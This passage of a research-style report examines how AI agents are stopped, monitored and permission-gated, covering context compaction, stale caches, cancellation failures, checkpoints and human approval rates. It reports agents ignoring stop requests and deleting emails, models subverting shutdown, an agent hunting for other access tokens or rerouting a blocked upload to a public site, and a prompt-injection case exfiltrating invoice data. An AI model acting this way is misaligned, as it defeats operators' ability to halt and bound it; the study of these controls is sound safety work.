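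Compaction, in which the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, is the clearest example of loss. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but told it not to act until the user gave permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait for permission.

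The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, but in 47 of them the agent happened not to delete anything. Someone watching only the agent's actions could not distinguish these 47 sessions from the 23 in which the instruction survived and the agent deleted nothing. However, an agent that had lost the instruction might delete the next email it came to.

In a broader test, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. On one set of tasks, the other models kept about 90% in 10,000-token conversations and fewer in longer ones. A separate program that extracted the constraints and appended them to the summary preserved over 90% in all three kinds of task. The harness could use the extracted constraints to define a meaningful state, such as "permission required before deletion".

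Persistent memory can lose information less visibly. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which memory systems merged old entries and dropped the limits that came with their sources. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. At the rental company, a customer's claim that refunds under €200 never need approval could turn into an entry that looks like company policy. An employee reading the entry would not see that a customer had made the claim.

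The strongest evidence of a hidden state concerns the working context. To avoid repeating calculations, a server often keeps a key-value cache, which stores the activations for text the model has already processed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, studied applications that reject one branch of an agent's work and remove it from the transcript but keep using the old cache. The agent's next task was to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient, and the rejected branch had contained the name of a different recipient.

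Zhang and Yang gave each model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript. Across 63 cases covering seven families of open-weight models, the document went to the wrong recipient 25 times with the old cache and never with the rebuilt one. Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three in none. When Zhang and Yang replaced only the unwanted name in the rejected branch with neutral text of equal length, all 25 failures disappeared, so the discarded content had caused them.

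This is a failure of observability in the strict sense, because the transcript and the new input were the same in both versions but the hidden state and the action differed. The visible text no longer determined the activations. It determines them again once the server rebuilds the cache, and caches that look up stored calculations by the exact text of the request do not have the problem. The finding applies to applications that keep a session's cache after rejecting part of its history. Zhang and Yang do not know whether commercial providers' hidden caches behave this way.

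### The stores and the standard's recommendations

The table applies ISO/IEC's four recommendations to states a designer might define for each store. The text and the cache of the working context are in separate rows.

| Store | Meaningful | Lasts long enough | Observable | Possible to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working context: text | Yes, if the designer names what matters, such as a rule being present | Yes, if the harness delays the next model call | Yes, except for hidden or encrypted text | Yes, by sending a saved prompt |
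| Working context: cache | No | Only until the server discards or changes it | Only with access to the server | Yes, by processing the chosen text afresh |
| Session history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by loading a saved transcript |
| Environment | Yes | Only if nobody else changes it | Only where the harness can query it | Partly; a backup restores a table but cannot recall an email |
| Persistent memory | Partly; an entry may have lost its source | Yes | Yes, entry by entry | Yes, by restoring a saved copy |

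Only session history fully satisfies all four recommendations, but the model acts directly on the working context, which may contain a faulty summary or an outdated cache. A company could therefore appear to follow the recommendations by showing its controller a complete transcript, even if the controller cannot see the working context.

The cache fails the test of meaning because no employee could interpret its numbers. The designer can avoid defining states for it by ensuring that it always matches the text. A company that runs its own server can check the match, but one that uses a commercial service may be able to record only that the cache's condition is unknown, and TS 8200 classifies uncertain states as unsafe. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that such a company resend the prompt in a form that forces the server to process it from scratch.

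They also tested whether better records help. They built a harness that logs all eight kinds of transfer and ran it on 120 normal runs and 120 with planted faults, such as lost constraints and outdated caches. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Records in a common tracing format revealed 23.3%, but also raised false alarms in 35% of the normal runs. The harness's transfer records revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. Fixed checks that did not call a model found 91.7% of the faults and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per transfer.

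This supports the middle view, because it shows that ordinary software can record much of the state that tool logs miss. But Shah and Kathrotia designed the faults around the same transfers that their harness records, so the detection rate would probably be lower for faults they had not anticipated. They have also not yet tested the method on agents in production.

### A test on agents

None of these papers measures the reachable set of an agent that uses tools. Cheng and colleagues' method could do this because it needs only the system's inputs and outputs. The refund agent would be a good candidate, and testers could create starting points by copying its runs at random moments, including just after compaction and while a payment is pending. The inputs would be the manager's and engineer's actual control points, and the readout would come from a copy of the booking database and a simulated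 payment provider. If outcomes are classed only as safe or unsafe, 166 runs from each of 64 starting points, or 10,624 in total, would meet the same confidence requirements as before. That is feasible for short refund cases but expensive for agents that work for six hours.

The testers should also count how often each instruction fails, because reaching a safe state once would not be enough. If 2,995 stops in a row succeed, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in a thousand fails under the tested conditions. This is the same bound with *N* = 1, because a failed stop is the only outcome of interest.

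Observability needs a different test, and Zhang and Yang's design is a good model for it. Testers would prepare pairs of runs that look alike to the controller but differ in one hidden respect, such as whether the summary kept the permission rule. The controller would then choose an instruction for each run. The display fails the test if the two runs call for different instructions and the controller cannot tell the runs apart.

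If controllers chose correctly from five state names, the existing standards would need little change. If they succeeded only with detailed transfer records, those records should become a requirement for agents. Sceptics would have the better case if some pairs remained indistinguishable even with those records, or if good results regularly disappeared when the company gave the agent a new kind of task. Whatever the results, the company would have to repeat the tests after replacing the model, because a guarantee for one system does not carry over to another.

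## Whether stopping a run leaves a safe state

A successful stop has to reach the agent, end its actions and leave the world in an acceptable condition. At the rental company, the employee's stop reached the migration agent and ended its work, but left the customer records split between two tables.

Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that requirements such as the safe halt in Article 14 of the EU AI Act rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system or when. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what it must preserve or when the system may resume.

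### An agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account on his blog and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent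 that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

Public records differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails in an AI-written summary, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The failed attempt to stop the agent is better documented, because the screenshot shows the messages and their times. It does not show whether the model received Yue's messages and continued anyway, or whether the harness held them back until the current work was finished.

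Yue could only send text from her phone, and the control point that worked was on the host computer, a Mac mini. In ISO/IEC's terms, the agent was out of control for someone using the phone but not for someone at the Mac mini. A company that tests its stop function should therefore test it from wherever the controller will be.

Perez also studied how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models independently coded about 1,400 incidents, and nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez retained. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while incidents of economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to do so. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because stopping a system before it causes harm seldom produces an incident report.

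### Asking a model to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested what models do when asked to stop mid-task. The agent had a harmless task, which was to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. In the interrupted runs, the agent received a notice after its first or second command that an operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it, in half of these runs, and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

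GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. After the halt notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. None of the 20 agents that received the notice in the command output acknowledged it, while all 20 that received it in the conversation, where it was more visible, did. Even then, they tended to finish the work before mentioning the halt.

When the notice appeared in the command output on the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed the whole check in all ten runs without a notice, so the stops were not cases of it finishing early.

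In a further experiment, Munirathinam changed the harness so that it searched every tool result for the notice and ended the loop as soon as the notice appeared. The task used simulated tools, and the six models came from four companies.

| | Runs that stopped | Actions after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harness ends the loop | 120 of 120 | 0 |
| Model receives only the notice | 28 of 120 (23%) | 195 |

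Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops. Each of the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of its 20 runs. The harness ended none of 60 runs without a notice.

The perfect score doesn't measure the model's behaviour, because the harness ends the loop before the model has another turn. As a sample, 120 successes would only rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. An engineer can get better assurance by reading the few lines of code that end the loop. That code works only inside a loop that the operator controls, and it wouldn't stop a program that the agent had started earlier.

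The results for these requests should also be read cautiously, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are far behind the best models of late 2026 and most of the figures rest on 20 runs per condition. Nor is ignoring a notice in a command's output clearly a fault. Attackers hide instructions in tool output, so a model that obeyed every "halt" there would let any website or customer email shut it down. That reason does not apply to the 20 runs in which the notice was part of the conversation.

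Evidence on newer models is indirect. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, several from 2026, in 1,072 simulated scenarios. A judging model rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average, but failures to respond properly to an interruption were among the less common types of failure. This suggests that current models handle an explicit interruption better than, say, misleading information. However, the scenarios lasted at most four turns, so they are weak evidence about agents that have been working for hours.

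### Training models to accept a stop

Some developers want to build acceptance of a stop into the model itself. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to accept shutdown. The gap between Gemini and the two OpenAI models shows that models can differ greatly in this respect. Munirathinam considers the remaining problem one of training and agent design.

Unlike a harness, a cooperative model can complete the one step that would otherwise leave a batch half moved, and it can explain what it was about to do. It is also less likely to work around an external stop. Munirathinam cites experiments in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

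A model trained to stop when asked will sometimes fail to, and how often may depend on the model, the task and the wording of the request. If a model complies 99% of the time, a company that stops agents 1,000 times a year can expect about ten failures. Training is therefore best used for the orderly part of a stop, when the controller asks the agent to wrap up its work. After a fixed number of seconds, the harness ends the run whether or not the agent has complied.

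### Actions that outlive the run

An action already under way may continue after the agent's loop ends. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six open-source frameworks (software libraries that developers use to build harnesses), including LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. Khan used short scripted programs instead of language models, so that any failure had to come from the framework.

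In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had confirmed the cancellation. The usual cause is that frameworks often run slow tools, such as one that sends an email, on a separate thread so that the rest of the program doesn't have to wait. Cancelling the run ends the wait for the tool but doesn't stop the thread, so the email can still go out after the screen shows "cancelled".

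Time limits also failed to stop some actions. In three frameworks, an action could take effect after the program reported a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action still took effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem in advance.

Pausing was also unreliable. Five of the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. Suppose the refund agent requests a €240 refund and, in the same step, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The customer could receive the email before the manager rejects the refund.

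These tests show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often. When Khan ran real models on tasks written to provoke the pausing failure, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem did not surface. Khan also found 13 public incident reports that corroborate the cancellation failures and a related one, in which a resumed run repeats an action.

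Khan's remedy is to route every outside action through a separate program, which refuses all further actions from a run once somebody cancels it. This blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. The protection holds only if no tool has another route to the outside world.

The server that runs the model can cause the same problem. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted 18 requests to vLLM, a program for running language models. Applications still received 170 tokens of the abandoned output, which had already been queued. If those tokens had completed a tool call, a poorly designed harness might have executed it.

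The RETIRE system uses versioned execution. Each attempt at a piece of work has a version number, which rises when the user changes the plan. The server checks this number again when it delivers output and discards anything from an old version. It also checks which stored calculations the new version may reuse, since an outdated cache can misdirect an agent. In a replay of two minutes of recorded interruptions to coding agents, the ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of nine final versions made progress. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens, and all nine final versions made progress.

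RETIRE leaves outside actions to the software that runs the agent. That software could apply the same rule to them by attaching the version number to each tool call and checking it immediately before the call takes effect. This would block a late refund order, but not one the payment provider has already accepted.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Perez compares an escalator, which generally stops safely at the press of a button, with a process plant, which has to be shut down in sequence. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops suddenly.

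The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that this may cause a robot arm to leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Schneider Electric explains that the choice depends on a risk assessment and the machine's function.

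| Category | Machine | Agent run | The migration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power | Kill the process and withdraw its credentials | A batch may be in both tables |
| 1 | Stop in order, then cut the power | Refuse new tool calls, finish or undo the current batch, save a record, then withdraw the credentials and end the process | Each customer is in one table, and the record shows which |
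| 2 | Stop in order, with the power on | Refuse new tool calls and finish or undo the current batch, but keep the context and credentials | The same, but the agent can start again |

Yue rushed to the Mac mini and performed a category 0 stop. Pressing Escape in Claude Code is closest to a category 2 stop because the agent keeps its context and permissions while it waits, although cancelling a command halfway is hardly a controlled stop. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is not allowed for a shutdown in case of danger. The same restriction would make sense for agents, because an agent that has misread its task should not keep its credentials while people work out what happened.

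Choosing between an immediate and an orderly stop means comparing two costs. Let *h* be the harm that the agent does per second while it winds up its work, and *g* the number of seconds this takes. Let *p* be the probability that an immediate stop interrupts a step halfway, and *c* the cost of repairing that step. The orderly stop is better if

*h* · *g* < *p* · *c*.

Suppose an orderly stop takes five seconds, and an immediate one has a 40% chance of causing damage that costs €200 to repair. Stopping immediately then has an expected repair cost of €80. If the agent is copying records without their phone numbers, at a cost of perhaps €2 a second, five more seconds cost about €10, so the company should let it finish the batch. If it is deleting backups, at a cost of thousands of euros a second, the company should stop it immediately. A harness could store this choice in advance for each tool,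 because nobody will do the calculation in the nine seconds that PocketOS had.

Unlike a motor, which needs power for as long as it turns, an agent only has to send an instruction once. A database server may go on executing a command after the agent's process has stopped, and a payment provider will process an order it has accepted. To stop the agent's effects, the company has to act where they occur, by ending the agent's database session or blocking the payment key at the provider.

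Machinery engineers also treat the emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", which supplements the measures that make the machine safe in normal use.

### Changing the plan instead

A category 2 stop makes sense if the agent can take a correction and continue properly. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents can do this with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and a forum. The user's first request was incomplete, partly wrong or too restrictive. The correction arrived after the agent had taken 60% as many steps as in an uninterrupted run.

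When the correction added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the other five models completed between 23% and 44%. Most successes came within about ten actions, so giving an agent more time after that helped little. When the correction replaced a mistake, Opus succeeded more than half the time, while agents that never received the correction almost always failed, which shows that the correction reached the agents and was useful.

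It is harder to tell how much the interruption itself lowered the agents' scores. The agents in the comparison runs never received the missing information, so the low scores may partly reflect difficult tasks. The corrections also changed the goal without requiring the agents to undo anything, whereas an employee's request to add the phone column requires the migration agent to go back and fill in the numbers for customers it has already moved.

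### Why a database can stop cleanly and an email cannot

Databases use a well-tested method, the transaction, to handle interruptions. A program opens a transaction, makes several changes and then commits them together. If the program stops before committing, the database discards the changes.

A transaction is atomic, so each batch moves completely or not at all. ISO/IEC's definition requires three other properties. The migration is *consistent* if rules such as "each customer appears once" hold before and after. It is *isolated* if an employee who looks up a customer during the migration does not see a half-finished batch. It is *durable* if a committed batch survives a power cut.

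None of this helps if the harness's boundaries are in the wrong place. Suppose the agent copies and deletes customer records with two separate tool calls. The model has to produce the second call after the first has finished, so each batch's records are in both tables for perhaps four of the ten seconds the batch takes. A stop at a random moment has a 40% chance of falling in that period. If the designer provides a single tool that does both in one transaction, the chance is zero, however the model behaves.

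The designer could go further and put the whole migration into one transaction, so that any stop would restore the old table. But a transaction that lasts for hours can block other users, and a fault near the end would undo all the work.

A transaction covers only the systems that take part in it. The rental company's database cannot make a customer's mail server discard a message or a bank return a payment. After what Khan calls the commit point, the tool can no longer revoke its action by itself. An email reaches this point when the mail system accepts it for delivery. The company can then send a correction or ask for its money back, but these are new actions with their own side effects, and the customer has still read the first email.

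The harness can postpone the commit point by delaying each outgoing message. The delay must be longer than the controller needs to notice the problem and stop the run. A one-minute delay would have been too short for Yue, who was still typing after three minutes.

### Restoring an earlier state

If stopping a run leaves an unsafe state, operators can try to repair it by restoring a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe to Resume?* that this can go wrong even if the software restores everything it saved. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems that save checkpoints, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and looked for five kinds of failure.

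| Failure | What it could mean at the rental company | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | The agent's task list returns to noon, but its working files are from two o'clock | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | A note that the new table passed its check survives, alongside a version of the table from before the check | 28.2% |
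| The outside world has changed | The agent sends a report to an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
| The repeated work takes a different course | The manager approved one plan, and the agent now follows another | 67.7% |
| An outside action remains but its record is gone | A refund has gone out, but the agent has it down as unpaid | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues used a broad test, counting any difference that could change the outcome of the task, and language models often act differently when they repeat their work. The two highest figures therefore do not mean that two-thirds of restored runs do damage. The results also depend on the type of checkpoint. One of the five systems, E2B, saves the files and memory of the agent's whole computing environment together. It had no cases of omitted or mismatched state, but it could not restore anything outside that environment.

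Lost records of outside actions were rare because few of the benchmark tasks involved such actions. To study these losses, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between each action and the note that recorded it. An agent that acted before making the note could repeat the action after recovery, while one that made the note first could skip an action that had never happened. Recovery failed in 90 of the 96 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it made the note first.

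The researchers placed each failure at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't describe an average stop. They do show that reordering the steps isn't enough, since neither order is safe. It helps to record that an action may or may not have finished. The refund agent's reservation does this by marking a refund as in progress without recording it as paid. If the payment request also carries a unique number, the harness can check that number with the provider after a stop. If the provider has no record of it, the harness sends the request again with the same number, and the provider will pay it only once.

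This works only if the provider recognises such numbers, and many services that agents use have nothing comparable. In those cases somebody has to check by hand, and until they do, the state remains unsafe even though the agent has stopped.

### What would settle the question

None of these studies tested a complete stop. Munirathinam's server task only read information, so stopping it could not have left anything in disorder. Khan's main tests involved no language model, Zou and colleagues never told an agent to stop, and Wu and colleagues studied what happens after a failure.

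A better test would combine current models with the harnesses that companies use, and give them a copy of a real database, a simulated payment provider and a test mail server. The testers would issue stops of all three categories and compare when the last outside action took effect with when the screen showed "stopped". They would then give the harness's record to an employee and ask which customers, payments and messages still needed attention. Finally, they would resume the run and count the actions it repeated or skipped.

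The timing of the stops matters more than their number. If the dangerous gap between an action and its record lasts a tenth of a second in every ten seconds, a random stop has a 1% chance of hitting it, and there is about a one in twenty chance that 300 random stops would all miss it. Testers should therefore time stops to fall within these gaps, as Wu and colleagues did.

If no action took effect after the screen showed "stopped", and employees could reliably account for everything the agent had done, it would be reasonable to treat *stopped* as a safe state for the tools in the test. If the harness failed, Khan's results suggest that engineers could often fix it. But if the only losses were emails and payments sent before anybody pressed the button, a better stop would not have prevented them. The company would have had to keep the agent from sending them.

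## Whether permissions can bound an open-ended set of actions

An agent with no tool for sending email cannot send an email by mistake, so nobody has to stop it in time. Permission gates apply the same principle by allowing a tool call, refusing it or holding it for approval before it takes effect. This makes a gate a control point in the sense of TS 8200. But a gate usually applies to one call at a time, and an agent with general tools can make more kinds of call than anyone can list.

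### How permission gates work

Nannini and colleagues use an email summariser to explain least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Suppose the rental company wants an agent to summarise the emails in its customer service inbox. The agent needs to read emails but not send or delete them, so the company gives it only the mail service's reading operation. If an email contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox, the model may try to follow it, but it has no tool that can delete emails.

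The company could instead write "do not delete emails" in the agent's standing instructions. Nannini and colleagues do not regard this instruction as a security control, because the model may not follow it. An attacker's email can override it, and compaction can remove it, as Summer Yue found. An agent with read-only access cannot delete anything, whatever its context contains.

Removing a tool is often too restrictive. The company can keep the tool and narrow its scope, for example by letting the agent send emails only to colleagues. The scope can also depend on what the agent has read. Once the agent has opened an email from outside the company, the harness could withdraw the agent's permission to send anything, because the email may contain an attacker's instructions.

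Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. Under the "just-in-time" arrangement that Nannini and colleagues describe, the agent receives a credential only for the action it is about to perform. The migration agent would then have access to the database only for the few seconds that a batch takes, rather than all night. This also makes stray credentials less dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which would have been useless to it if they had expired.

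Some actions, such as deleting a table, are right in some cases and wrong in others. The harness can hold such a call until a person or another program approves it, so the protection depends on the approver's judgement.

Every gate also depends on knowing what a tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort tools into categories such as sending, spending and deleting, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 new tools, many deliberately ambiguous, the model's full set of action labels matched the human annotators' labels for 69% of tools, and its main label matched for 90%. The annotators also worked only from the descriptions, so a misleading description could have fooled them too.

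### What the European cybersecurity draft covers

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), ends in the definitions, before the first requirement, and contains nothing specific about agents or limiting their privileges. The definitions include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will process, such as a document or web page. The table of contents lists Clause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, on page 35 and the next clause on page 36, which leaves little room for detail.

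Nannini and colleagues list open-ended code execution as a risk that the draft flags, but they worked from a January 2026 version and caution that the text may change. There is also some reason to expect rules on privileges, because OWASP AI Exchange, an open security project, contributed 70 pages to the draft, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The project's own guidance, *Input threats*, refers to a control called "least model privilege" and recommends recording each decision to permit or deny an action in a log that the agent cannot modify.

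Even a detailed clause on privileges might not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting a database table because it misread its task. The draft focuses on resilience against unauthorised third parties, and no attacker is involved in such a mistake. CEN-CENELEC state that the draft does not replace requirements on human oversight. The public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the standard in January 2027.

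### One permission, countless commands

Permission to use a shell covers every command that the shell can run. Claude Code lets users write rules for commands that may run without a prompt, and these rules are often very broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. The company reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule allowing one is almost as broad as a rule allowing any shell command.

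Approving commands one at a time does not solve this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", where approval authorises everything in the script. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. Users who tire of prompts can often click "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this silently widens what the agent may do.

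Limiting the resources that commands can reach is more promising, for instance with an isolated container like the one suggested for the refund agent. This protection weakens when a coding agent has to deliver its work, because it then needs access to something other people use.

### Harm with valid permissions

In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and copies may exist on the user's computer and on a remote server. The agent listed the remote branches and deleted those that matched a pattern. Anthropic says the user may have meant only the local ones.

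The session's access evidently included deleting remote branches, so the agent did not have to bypass any controls. Narrower access would have prevented this deletion, but it would also have prevented any remote clean-up the user wanted. Access rules determine who may delete a branch, but they cannot establish which branches a user wanted deleted.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were also concerned that an agent can respect its permissions and still exceed its task. The paper adds that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. In another case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. A company that closes one route therefore has to consider other routes the agent could take to the same result.

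Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable, a risk that Koch considers characteristic of agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's rule that the auditor receive only the totals.

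To detect this, Hossain and colleagues track where each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z*′ after reading the inputs *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, the software records at least the combined ancestry of all the inputs:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

Before the agent sends anything, the software compares the file's history with the user's rule and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown, meaning the record is incomplete. It blocks violations and unknown cases.

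The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a benchmark. With one agent, using it as a gate reduced the share of unsafe effects that occurred from 43.3% to 5.0%. The software cannot rely on ancestry alone, because a file containing only the totals also descends from the raw rows. It also has to consider how the agent produced the file.

### How small risks add up

A gate that rarely fails may still be inadequate for a long run. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful and passes the gate. If the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such action in *n* actions is

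*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

| Harmful actions that pass the gate | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The probability *p* is the product of how often the agent attempts something harmful and how often the gate misses it. Suppose the agent makes one harmful attempt per 1,000 actions. A gate that misses 17% of harmful attempts leaves a 16% chance of harm in a run of 1,000 actions. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a gate that misses only one harmful attempt in a hundred.

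Harmful actions are probably not independent, because one misread instruction can affect everything that follows. If 100 runs of 1,000 actions each contain 100 harmful actions, all in the same run, then 99 runs cause no harm, although the average is still one harmful action per thousand. The 63% estimate, which assumes independence, would then greatly overstate how many runs go wrong and understate the damage in the one that does.

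The arithmetic is also a reason to reserve human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls made through the company's programming interface and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain about eight, few enough for an employee to consider each one carefully. But Claude classified the calls with little information about the customers' systems, and an ordinary deletion is reversible only if somebody has a backup.

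### How people use approvals

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so to improve a plan rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic ran a better test by planting a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic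 also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic alternative.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the period in which Claude works before it stops or the user interrupts.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That would be reasonable for reversible work, but interrupting Claude after it has sent an email doesn't unsend it.

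Independent studies support the concern about approvals, but not always the explanation that people are tired. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people reviewing agent-written code. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely, and their comments suggested declining scrutiny more than justified trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved some type of action without close review. Those who knew of security incidents involving agents were no more careful.

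The results of Yan's experiment are harder to explain by fatigue. The experiment had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

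The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not make participants more careful. The group that used them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group that approved each action. Participants with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

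Better information in the approval prompt may help more. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
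| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 approvals would take more than nine hours.

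### Approval by a second model

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a second model decides whether an action may proceed. The agent can read files and edit within the project without this check. For most other actions, the harness sends the second model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It omits the agent's explanations because they could persuade the second model to approve an action, and the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

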